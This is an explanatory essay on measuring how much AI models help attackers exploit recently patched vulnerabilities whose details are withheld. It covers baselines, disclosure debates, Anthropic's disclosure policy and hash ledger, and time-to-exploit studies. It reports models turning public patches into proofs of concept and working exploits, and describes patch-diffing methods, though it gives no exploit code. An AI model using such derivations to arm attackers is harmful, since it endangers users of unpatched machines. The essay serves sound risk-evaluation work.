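# Measuring how much AI models help attackers when exploit details are deliberately withheld

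## Why the comparison point matters

Developers of AI models try to measure how much a model would help someone who wants to break into computers. They call the extra help uplift, and they use it to write a refusal policy, the rules for which requests a model answers, for whom and under what conditions. Uplift depends on what the attacker could have done without the model. That is hard to determine for software flaws, because the people who find and fix them publish some facts at once and keep others private for a time, so the internet may contain only part of the answer to a request about hacking.

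A user might ask a model to reproduce a vulnerability in a web browser three days after the browser's maker patched it. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), a June advisory for the Chrome browser, gives a fair idea of what the user can read. It announces 33 security fixes and describes one of them in a single line: CVE-2026-12437, a critical "use after free" in a component called WebShare, reported by Google itself on 25 May. A CVE is a public identifier and short record for one vulnerability. "Use after free" means that the program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it back.

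The advisory also links to a log of the code changes in the new version, so a patient reader can look for the patch itself. But Google may restrict access to the bug report "until a majority of users are updated with a fix", and for longer if the flaw is in a library that other projects also use and have not yet fixed. Google routinely includes this notice, as it did in August for Chrome 152, a release with 327 security fixes (Google, 2026).

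Suppose the closed report contains a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the vulnerability, often only causing a crash. The finder has also written an exploit, which is working code that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine. Both are withheld details, meaning facts about a known vulnerability that its finder or vendor keeps private. An exploit is much harder to make than a proof of concept. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several models from the AI company Anthropic 21 recently patched vulnerabilities in the core of Microsoft Windows. Claude Opus 4.8 produced proofs of concept for 15 of them but no exploits. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, produced 18 proofs of concept and 8 exploits.

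Before the patch, the browser flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that its vendor does not know of or has not yet patched. It is now an N-day, which means it is public and patched but still present on every machine that has not updated. Each machine has its own patch gap, the time between the publication of the fix and its installation there. These gaps can last days or weeks even where updates are automatic. Xiao and colleagues report that Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Firefox is developed in public, and the fixes in their sample were visible in its source code for a median of 19 days before they were released to users.

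On day three, the flaw can probably still be exploited on many machines. The user may own some of them and want a proof of concept to check that the update worked, which is a common use among defenders.

### Uplift as a subtraction

A tempting reply to the request is that the vulnerability is public, so helping adds nothing. Checking that reply takes two definitions. The information state is the exact list of materials about a vulnerability that an attacker can get on a given date. Here it contains the advisory, the CVE record, the old code and the new code, and it does not contain the triggering input or the exploit. The baseline is what the same attacker would achieve in the same information state without the model being tested. Uplift is then the attacker's success with the model minus the baseline:

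> uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

With invented figures:

Within a week, 30 of 100 attackers have a working exploit with the model, compared with 12 of 100 without it. The uplift is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

The "within a week" matters. An exploit that arrives after everyone has updated is worth little, so "success" needs a deadline.

Many published scores measure only performance with the model, with no baseline to subtract. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are models that can run tools and commands, on 1,507 past vulnerabilities in open-source software. For each one, the agent must produce an input that crashes the unpatched version of the program but not the patched version. The score is the share of vulnerabilities for which it succeeds. This is useful, but nobody attempts the same tasks without the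 model, so treating the score as uplift assumes a baseline of zero.

The score also changes with the information state. Wang and colleagues defined four levels: the code alone, then adding a written description of the flaw, then a trace of the crash, then the patch. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities from the code alone and about 9% with the description, and did much better again with the crash trace and the patch. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses the description level for its own tests, on the grounds that the two richer levels leak parts of the solution. That choice would be slightly wrong for the browser user. The test should include the patch, which is public on day three, but not the crash trace, which is in the closed report. None of CyberGym's four levels fits, since the only one with the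 patch also includes the trace.

(The rates themselves are history. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* gives a CyberGym score of 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since released models that match or beat Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.)

### A baseline that is too low, and one that is too high

If the testers give the comparison group computers with no internet connection or debugger, and only 2 of 100 people succeed, the measured uplift rises from 18 points to 28. The extra 10 points reflect the help that search engines and ordinary security tools provide, which any real attacker already has. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes controlled trials that compare AI help with existing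 resources such as search engines. It also notes that Amazon's danger threshold counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports, according to an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite, and much longer when no usable proof of concept exists. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks, took a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in the projects that Google tests continuously. Those fuzzers had no patch to guide them, so the comparison is unfair to them. Still, on day three the model should be compared mainly with a skilled person using a debugger. A baseline that leaves that person out is too low for any attacker who has those skills or can hire someone who does.

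When a company is deciding about its own model, the baseline should also include other AI models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) sets its baseline at little or no use of AI, which works for measuring how AI as a whole changes the risk but overstates what one more model adds when attackers can already use several others. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and found that some comparison groups had basic internet search, some had other software, and some had access to human experts. They warn that readers will misinterpret the estimate if the reference point isn't stated. They also point out a problem with updating the baseline as freely available models improve. Each new model may add little to the one before while the total uplift keeps rising, which one interviewee called a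 "boiling frog" problem. It is probably best to report uplift over both little or no AI and the models already available, and to label each comparison.

Testers make the opposite mistake when they assume that a public CVE means a public exploit, and give the comparison group a working copy. With that exploit, 28 of 100 succeed, so uplift falls to 2 points and refusing the request looks pointless. But no attacker has that copy on day three, and the model may be supplying the piece that the finder withheld.

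This assumption is often wrong. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, collected 470,921 reports of proofs of concept from 13 public databases and matched them to the 234,982 CVEs on record in July 2024. They found no proof of concept for 78.9% of the CVEs. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, found that about 49% of 841 newer CVEs in software with public source code had no proof of concept in the advisory. They add that researchers often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons, since advisories exist mainly to tell administrators what to update. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) similarly states that CVE reports mostly offer descriptions and metadata, and that even professional teams struggle to reproduce a flaw from them.

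Dang and colleagues name deliberate withholding as one of several causes, so the 78.9% is not the share withheld on purpose. Only 18.5% of the reports they collected carried a CVE number, so some proofs of concept surely exist that they could not match to a CVE, and others vanished when the websites hosting them closed. Their figure measures what a diligent searcher can find under the CVE's name. That is close to what a baseline needs, though an attacker with better sources would find more.

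Even a published report may not be enough to reproduce a vulnerability. Dang and colleagues had security researchers try to reproduce 150 reported vulnerabilities. The researchers managed 42 from the reports alone and 118 after adding their own knowledge and tools. Counting all 150 as "available" in a baseline therefore overstates what an attacker could do with the reports, because 76 also took expert work and the researchers never reproduced the other 32.

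### What a model can add

The Frontier Model Forum describes dangerous assistance as specialized knowledge, troubleshooting or step-by-step instruction that cuts the expertise, resources or time an unskilled attacker needs. For a partly public vulnerability, it helps to divide this assistance into facts, derivations from public facts, skill, and speed.

The comparison is simple when the user wants a fact, such as which versions of the browser have the flaw or whether anyone has posted a proof of concept. If the answer is on the internet, the model saves the user a search and little else, so the fact that the information is publicly available fully answers the concern that the model helped an attacker.

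A derivation is a new piece that someone works out from public ones. In the browser case, the obvious example is working back from what the developers changed in the patch to the input that triggered the bug. Ullah and colleagues tested something like this with CVE-Genie, a system of cooperating AI agents, on 15 vulnerabilities that it could already reproduce reliably from full information. It reproduced 11 without the advisory and its proof of concept, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the CVE description and the source code. These cases were easy by design, so the drop from 15 matters more than the absolute success rate.

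One case from Ullah and colleagues also shows how looking up an answer can be mistaken for working it out. The flaw was in sqlparse, a library that breaks up database queries. With the advisory removed, their system recovered the triggering input from a regression test, a small check that the developer had added alongside the fix. The test closely resembled the missing proof of concept, so the input was still public in a different file. Xiao and colleagues prevented this in their test on 18 Firefox patches. They gave the models the code change without the regression test, the name of the component, the severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. They withheld the advisory text, the finder's triggering input and the rest of the restricted bug report. Mythos Preview still produced 14 proofs of concept and turned 8 of them into exploits that ran code of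 the attacker's choosing in the stand-alone JavaScript engine. That is hard to explain as retrieval. Everything the models received was public or could have been, and they produced what Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had kept in the closed report.

Skill is the difference between what an expert and a beginner can do with the same materials. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a study with 38 novices and 101 task attempts, participants who received AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those who had only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). Both groups could look up public information, so access to it doesn't explain the difference. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomised trial, with 157 people, for the UK's AI Security Institute. On the easiest of three attacks,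 AI access raised completion by 18 points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The trial's estimates were generally not statistically significant, nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, and the models date from 2025, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. It does suggest that the definition of uplift has to hold the attacker fixed, because a single average over novices and technical participants would not describe either group.

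A model may also help an attacker who would have succeeded anyway to succeed sooner, which can be decisive with an N-day because the exploit has to be ready before the target is patched. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. If a machine restarts and applies the patch on day 11, and the attacker working alone would need three weeks, the model turns a useless exploit into a useful one. But if the comparison gives the attacker a year either with or without the model, both attempts succeed and the measured uplift is zero. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though again without statistical significance.

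"It's publicly available" is therefore a sufficient answer if the browser user wants the advisory explained, but not if the user wants the triggering input, lacks the skill to use what is public, or has ten days before the target updates.

To quantify a model's help with such a request, an evaluator first lists what is public that day, which depends partly on the deadlines that finders set for vendors. The evaluator then estimates how else an attacker could get the missing pieces, since a rival researcher may derive them or a broker may sell them. The next step is to compare attackers' success with and without the model, using fuller formulas that account for time and different kinds of attacker. The evaluator then converts the difference in success into an estimate of harm, which depends on how many machines are still unpatched and who would bother to attack them. A developer can decide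 which requests the model should refuse, and from whom, only after these steps.

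## What disclosure rules hold back, and for how long

How much an attacker can read about a flaw on a given day depends on disclosure customs, which security researchers have argued over for more than thirty years. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything about a vulnerability, with or without a patch. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a patch or a deadline. Coordinated disclosure is now the usual practice, which is why the browser user on day three has an advisory and a patch but no triggering input. The old arguments still matter for measurement because they concern a question much like that of uplift, namely what attackers would have managed without the published details.

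### Vendor secrecy and Bugtraq

In the early years of computer networks, users who found a security flaw told the vendor and kept quiet. From 1988 they could also report it to CERT, a clearing house that checked reports, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix existed. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) recalls that vendors were in no hurry to fix flaws because CERT had promised not to publish before they did. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

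Bugtraq, a public mailing list started in 1993, was a reaction to the practice of reporting flaws quietly to vendors. Its members posted the details of flaws for anyone to read, sometimes with a working exploit and more often with a workaround. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999), Jeremy Rauch, whose company maintained the list, argues that quiet reporting is based on the mistaken belief that honest finders discover flaws first. He says attackers often have an exploit for months before an honest finder calls the vendor, and exploits also tend to surface between the report and the patch. Rauch concedes that full disclosure gives dangerous code to careless people. On his account, the hard question is how much harm the flaw would have caused if nobody had disclosed it.

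In November 1994, Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, asked on the list for proof that disclosure produced good patches faster. He said it seemed only to push vendors into releasing fixes with less testing. A user called der Mouse (1994) replied, in the thread *full disclosure*, that this hardly mattered to someone with no vendor. One of der Mouse's machines ran NetBSD, a free operating system that its users maintain themselves, and another ran an old release because there was no money to upgrade it. Der Mouse could not tell whether these machines were vulnerable without the details, so publishing them had a benefit even if it never made vendors faster.

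### Code Red

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye published a detailed advisory about a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server. Microsoft released a bulletin and a patch the same day, according to *Security Firm Blamed For Code Red Costs* (McWilliams, 2001). Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), began exploiting the flaw on 12 July. It spread slowly at first because a programming error made every copy try the same list of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, according to measurements in *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002).

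Richard Smith of the Privacy Foundation blamed eEye. In *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, Smith (2001) called one research firm's $2 billion estimate of the worm's cost "total hype", but even a hundredth of that would be $20 million. He thought eEye could have avoided the cost by giving the details only to Microsoft and telling everyone else where to get the patch.

This claim was about the uplift from an advisory rather than a model. Marc Maiffret (2001) of eEye posted a reply the same day that addressed the baseline. Maiffret wrote that Code Red was an almost identical copy of an April worm that had used a different, unpublished flaw in IIS. Whoever adapted it already knew how to turn a flaw in that server into a worm. Maiffret added that many attackers had tools for comparing the files in a Microsoft patch with the files they replaced, and could find a flaw from the patch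 and the bulletin alone.

Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, took up the same points a few days later in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001). He observed that Code Red exploited the flaw by a more sophisticated method than the one eEye had described. He thought eEye's announcement probably triggered the worm, but that Microsoft's bulletin could have done so just as well.

Maiffret was defending an employer, but made technical claims on a mailing list where many readers could check them. Those claims make it unlikely that Code Red's author needed eEye's details, but they leave open whether the details helped less skilled people. The April worm is weak evidence for Maiffret's case, since McWilliams reports that it did not spread widely. It does show a drawback of secrecy that Smith had left out. Microsoft had fixed the April flaw silently, so the makers of intrusion detection systems,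 which watch networks for known attacks, did not know what to look for.

In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that five recent worms had each exploited a flaw for which someone had published step-by-step instructions (Culp, 2001). Some of the worms had reused the published file names and code. Culp thought the instructions didn't help administrators, who can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works. He also thought publication didn't frighten people into patching, since the worms spread even though fixes for some of the flaws had been available for as much as a year. He wanted researchers to publish only which products a flaw affected, what damage it could do and how to protect against it. He expected that withholding the rest would not end worms but would "raise the bar" for novices.

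Large companies and security vendors liked Culp's essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). Still, Culp's description of a proper advisory is close to what Google now publishes for Chrome. The reused code is the best evidence in the dispute that published exploits help some attackers, but Levy's account of Code Red shows that Culp was wrong to treat all five worms alike.

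Levy also doubted that anyone could keep details inside a trusted group. Earlier closed mailing lists had leaked, and one body connected with CERT would give advance notice to any business that paid $2,500 a year. Open-source software made secrecy even harder, because anyone who reads an update can see the flaw it fixes. An evaluator deciding which details count as "withheld" has to consider that someone who receives them legitimately may pass them on.

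### What each side has to assume

Schneier's 2001 essay gives the two camps a common measure, the "window of exposure", which both want to make small. It is the area under a graph of the danger from one vulnerability over time. The danger rises when someone discovers the flaw, rises again as the news spreads, jumps when someone writes an exploit that unskilled people can run, and falls after the patch, though never to zero.

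With invented figures:

If a secret flaw carries 1 unit of danger a day and the vendor takes 200 days to fix it, the total danger is 200 units. If the finder publishes the flaw, the danger rises to 10 units a day, but the embarrassed vendor patches it in 15 days, so the total is 150.

Publication is therefore the better choice here. But if the vendor would have fixed the secret flaw in 60 days anyway, the secret period totals only 60 units, and secrecy is better. If attackers already have the flaw, so that the secret period carries 5 units a day, those 60 days total 300 units and publication is better again. Secrecy therefore helps only if attackers would not find the flaw themselves and vendors fix flaws without public pressure. This calculation also omits people who are slow to install the patch. Publication helps them only if defenders act on it faster than attackers do.

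Schneier disputed both assumptions behind secrecy in a 2007 exchange with Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls. In *Debating Full Disclosure*, he argued that attackers are good at discovering secret flaws and that vendors fix flaws only to avoid bad publicity. The harm falls mostly on users, so without public pressure a vendor has little reason to spend money on a fix. Schneier accepted that giving the vendor a head start was a good idea, but only if the threat of publication remained.

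*The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (Ranum, 2007) argues that after ten years of disclosure, new vulnerabilities were appearing at much the same rate as before. If publicity could pressure vendors into making safe products, Ranum argued, it would have done so by then. In Ranum's view, disclosure had instead given security companies free marketing and created a grey market in which researchers sold exploits to the highest bidder. Much of the essay is about the bad motives of people who publish flaws, which have no bearing on whether publishing works. The argument about results is better, though a constant rate of discovery could also mean that more people were looking.

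Ranum had made similar complaints before. A researcher writing as Weld Pond had answered that silence would reduce the number of unskilled attackers but favour those who could find or buy flaws themselves, since each secret would stay useful for many months. Both could be right, because withholding an exploit may hinder a novice a great deal but a well-funded group hardly at all.

### Do vendors need public pressure?

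In *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits*, a Microsoft blog post, David LeBlanc disagrees with both essayists. He replies to Schneier that Microsoft routinely fixed flaws nobody outside the company knew about, and that it found many more internally than outsiders reported. He also points to OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers fix bugs without waiting to learn whether anyone can exploit them. LeBlanc is an interested party, but his account is enough to refute Schneier's claim that full disclosure is the *only* reason vendors patch.

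*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) modelled how long vendors took to patch flaws with and without public disclosure, using combined records from CERT's coordination centre and SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than others.

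The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analyses data that the researchers later shared, and its results are less reassuring than its author believed. The data cover 2,242 records from 2001 to 2003, of which 2,081 end in a patch. Before any adjustment, publicly disclosed flaws stayed open longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about. The blogger suggests that finders tend to report the most severe flaws privately and that vendors deal with those first, which would hide any benefit of publicity. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer, or 63% longer in a later version of the model.

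The 35% appears to have the wrong sign. The blogger used a Cox model, a standard method for analyzing the time until an event, in this case the patch. A positive coefficient means the patch comes sooner. The coefficients for severity and open-source software are also positive, which matches Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors patch severe flaws and open-source software faster. Read the same way, the results suggest that vendors patched privately reported flaws *faster* on average even after the adjustment, although the direction reverses for 2003. The blogger admits that the model also fits poorly.

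The best evidence that disclosure speeds up patches comes from one research group's work on flaws from the early 2000s, and finders did not choose at random which flaws to publish. A credible threat of publication probably did make vendors patch faster then. Nobody knows how many days it saves now that vendors run their own security teams and ship automatic updates.

### Do attackers find the flaws anyway, and who moves first?

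In 2004, Eric Rescorla, a computer security researcher, raised the more basic question of whether finding flaws is worthwhile. Announcing a flaw exposes everyone who has not yet patched it. This is worth doing if attackers were about to find the same flaw, or if each fix noticeably reduces the number left. But if a program contains a very large number of flaws, attackers will probably find different ones, and removing a few leaves the program about as unsafe as before, so finding them might do more harm than good.

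Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter answered Rescorla by studying OpenBSD. Ozment's doctoral dissertation reports evidence that people were finding vulnerabilities in OpenBSD at a falling rate, as expected if fewer were left to find. It also gives strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently find the same flaw. Both findings count against his argument, but OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful, so a decline there doesn't prove one in ordinary commercial software. People disagree about how often independent finders discover the same flaw (LeBlanc thought it rare), and exploit prices offer another way to study the question.

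The Code Red worm provides a clear, though rather old, measurement of how quickly owners patch. Each day, Moore and colleagues surveyed 10,000 machines chosen at random from those the worm had infected on 19 July. During the last week of July, when the worm was in the news and a second outbreak was forecast for 1 August, the patched share grew by only about 1.5% a day. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the second outbreak had begun. The sample makes defenders look slower than they were overall, because everyone in it had already gone a month without patching when the survey started. But these were the machines a worm could use, and publishing more detail would not have helped their owners.

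*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. With full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target systems, and the risk of a first attack on any given day was higher. According to a summary of the study from a Temple University course, attacks started earlier with full disclosure, but their total volume did not change.

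That result is the most useful one here for measuring uplift. If limited disclosure mostly delays attacks, withholding a detail protects systems only for a time, and a model that reconstructs the detail on day three removes the rest of the delay.

### Deadlines

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between these positions. The finder sends the vendor a private report, usually with an input that triggers the flaw so the vendor can confirm it, and sets a date for publication. The vendor reproduces the problem, works out which versions it affects, and writes and tests a patch. If several products share the faulty code, an outside coordinator may bring in the other vendors. The vendor then releases the patch with an advisory, and the finder publishes a fuller account, often after a further wait so users can update. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder may publish without a patch. Google's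 Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days in widely used software, follows published deadlines like these.

Even the fiercest supporters of openness came to accept similar limits. Schneier wanted researchers to tell vendors they would publish in a few weeks, and then do so. He also agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible. At the time, CERT gave vendors 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing 30 days of secrecy.

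Anthropic uses its Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it aims to publish details 30 days after reporting a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days after reporting any other, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. These periods apply to reports from 1 January 2027. Earlier reports stay under the previous policy, which has a 90-day deadline.

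For a flaw attackers are already using, the target is seven days, and a maintainer who is working on a fix can get seven more. In other cases, a maintainer who is making progress may get 14 more. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the original period runs out.

Anthropic normally waits 30 days after a patch is released before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. It may shorten the wait if the details are already public or if defenders need them to stop an attack, and may lengthen it if the patch is hard to deploy.

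Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 1 February 2027, with a deadline of 3 March. If the maintainer releases a patch on 21 February, the flaw's existence becomes public that day, and the full technical details normally follow on 23 March. During those 30 days, attackers have access to the patch but not to Anthropic's full account of the flaw. If there is no patch by 3 March and no extension, Anthropic publishes some details anyway, but the policy doesn't specify how much.

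Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck notes that the earlier policy had a 45-day wait after a patch. A maintainer who used the full 90 days could therefore keep the complete details from the public for 135 days. Under the new policy, the maximum for a critical flaw is 60 days, so a test that treats Anthropic's details of critical flaws as secret will go out of date more than twice as fast.

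Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, thinks the earlier wording contradicts itself, since it promises details as soon as a patch appears and also promises to hold full details back. The wording could describe two stages, a short notice followed by the complete analysis, but it never specifies what belongs in the first. An evaluator who needs to know what information was available about a flaw on a given date should check what Anthropic had published about it by then, rather than infer this from the policy.

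### How much Anthropic is holding back

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of these findings, which gives a rare view of the size of a private stock. On 2 November 2026 it listed 37,966 candidates. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, counted before anyone checks it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. It would be unsafe to apply that rate to the other 31,590, because the confirmed figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and Anthropic gives priority to the more severe findings.

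By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629 findings, about 12%, which left roughly 4,460 with no known patch. Some of these are false alarms, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without telling anyone. Anthropic has not yet had the capacity to report many other confirmed bugs. The disclosure deadlines apply only to flaws it has reported, so they don't cover these bugs.

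Attackers have no advisory or patch to study for nearly all of these flaws, but no disclosure rule stops them from searching the same code with another model. Garrity mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

The dashboard also has a ledger with 7,349 entries, which lets Anthropic prove later that it knew about a flaw without revealing the flaw now. The ledger uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string. The same document always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to recover the document from the string.

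Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company records each finding in a document with a fixed format, which includes the project, the location of the flaw in the code, a description, technical details, steps to reproduce the flaw and several other items. It then publishes only a hash of this document. When the disclosure window closes, the company normally releases the document, and anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, the document has not changed since the hash was published. The document contains too much free text for anyone to guess its contents before its release. Hashing short statements such as "there is a flaw in OpenSSL" would be much less safe, because a reader could hash a few thousand likely statements and look for a match.

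The document contains the hash of the proof of concept, not the file itself. Anthropic can therefore keep the triggering input private and still prove later that it had that input, although the written steps for reproducing the flaw may make the input easy to rebuild.

A matching hash proves that the document existed, but not that the flaw is real or that Anthropic found it first. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared on the site, so an outsider should rely on the date when someone independent first saved a copy. The number of entries does not equal the number of secret flaws, because Anthropic keeps the hashes of withdrawn and duplicate findings in the ledger. Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November because it had found many duplicates.

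Before the maintainer is told about a flaw, its entry shows only the hash and the commitment date. After the report, the entry also shows the flaw's status, severity and discovery date. The project's name and the type of bug appear only when the disclosure window closes. Until then, a reader knows that a serious flaw exists somewhere among hundreds of projects, which is of almost no use to an attacker.

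In mid-2026 Garrity complained that the ledger had stalled. It had listed 27 fixed findings since its launch nearly three weeks earlier, although Anthropic's announcement referred to 88 published advisories. Ten undisclosed findings were past the 90-day deadline, and another 168 would reach it within a month. The ledger also omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only vulnerability Anthropic had named when announcing the programme. It listed a flaw in the publishing software Ghost without a CVE number, although the flaw already had one, CVE-2026-26980.

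Both numbers now appear on the dashboard. When Garrity wrote, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings out of 23,019 candidates. By November the reports had more than tripled, while the candidates had grown by about 65%. The ledger is clearly being updated again, and the dashboard lists about 95 CVE records by name, where Garrity had found 14. The rest of the 230 CVE records that Anthropic counts belong to findings whose window is still open or whose record the issuing authority hasn't yet published. These totals don't show whether Anthropic has since met its deadlines, which was the more serious part of the complaint. For measuring a baseline, the date a detail actually came out matters more than the date it was due.

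### Who holds what

Information about a vulnerability becomes public piece by piece. The table lists the pieces in their usual order under coordinated disclosure. A leak, an attack or discovery by someone else can make any of them public earlier.

| Item | Who holds it at first | When it normally becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | The finder, the vendor and any coordinator | With the advisory, at the patch or the deadline. A ledger hash may appear earlier but does not identify the product. |
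| Affected versions | The vendor, and usually the finder | With the advisory |
| Patch | The vendor, and sometimes a finder who has proposed one | On release. In open-source projects the changed code may be visible days or weeks before users receive it. |
| Cause | The finder and the vendor | In outline with the advisory, and in full about 30 days after the patch under Anthropic's new policy. A skilled reader may work it out from the patch on the first day. |
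| Triggering input | The finder and the vendor | With the full technical details, or when the vendor opens the bug report. Sometimes a test in the patch gives it away, and sometimes nobody ever publishes it. |
| Exploit | Whoever has written one, which may be the finder, an attacker or nobody | No normal date. The finder may never release it, and a third party may publish one at any time after the patch. |

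## Estimating when attackers get an exploit without a model

Unlike most information about a vulnerability, an exploit has no normal publication date. To measure what a model adds on day three, an evaluator therefore has to estimate when attackers would have had a working exploit without the model.

Researchers can estimate when attackers would get an exploit without a model by building exploits from patches and timing the work, or by recording when real attacks begin. They had tried both methods long before language models could write exploits.

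### Two early studies

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for attacks that began before the flaw they used was disclosed. They worked at the antivirus company Symantec, which had records of the programs people had downloaded on 11 million computers. For each flaw with a CVE number, they took the malicious files that Symantec had since linked to it and searched the old records for when any of those files first appeared. Attackers had used 18 flaws before disclosure, and 11 of these were not previously known to have been used that early. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a median of about eight months.

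Most of these early attacks were small. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, report that 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. For a typical flaw on their list, then, a few attackers had a working exploit many months early, and a much larger number got one only after the flaw became public. An evaluator therefore has to decide which group's baseline to estimate.

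The study covers only Windows software and Symantec's customers. It missed about eight known zero-days a year, including some that attackers delivered through web pages. Its records start in 2008, so some attacks probably lasted longer than it could measure.

Bilge and Dumitras also found that attackers were using 42% of the flaws in their field data within 30 days of disclosure. An earlier study by Frei, which they cite, found that 94% of exploits appeared within 30 days, but it counted exploits in public archives, many of which attackers never used. The 94% figure therefore measures publication rather than use in attacks, and the current data also mix the two.

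*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) measured how long it takes to turn a patch into an exploit. Many patches add a check that rejects dangerous input. The researchers' system compared the old and new versions of a program, located the added check, and used a solver (software that searches for values meeting a set of conditions) to find an input that would fail it. The system then confirmed that the input made the old version misbehave, though the researchers did this by hand in two cases. The method worked for all five Microsoft programs in the study, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. The researchers knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws.

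It took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines that use Windows Update to check for new patches, so whoever received a patch first could attack many of the others before they downloaded it. One proposed fix was to send out patches encrypted and release a short key once everyone had a copy.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that Brumley and colleagues had not produced working exploits and had automated only one step of many. That is mostly right. They counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, including inputs that only crashed the program, which are proofs of concept. But one of their inputs could read protected files, and in three other cases they eventually took control of the program by repeating the attack. Their method also handles only flaws that a vendor fixes by adding a check. Still, it showed that a patch can reveal the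 triggering input within minutes, even when the finder publishes nothing. Turning that input into a reliable exploit was the slow part, and Anthropic's models have now done this for some Firefox patches.

### Why the current figures disagree

Security companies now publish a "time to exploit" every year, and the results range from several months to less than zero. Most of these results depend on lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), flaws that someone has used in a real attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps one list, and VulnCheck keeps a longer one. In 2025 CISA added 245 flaws and VulnCheck added 884, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

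VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days from the publication of a CVE to the first evidence of exploitation. The security company Rapid7 (2026) gives a median of 5.0 days from publication to when the CVE is added to CISA's list. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a mean of minus seven days, so attacks began on average a week before the patch. IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026) reports a mean of minus one day from Qualys, which sells software that scans for unpatched machines.

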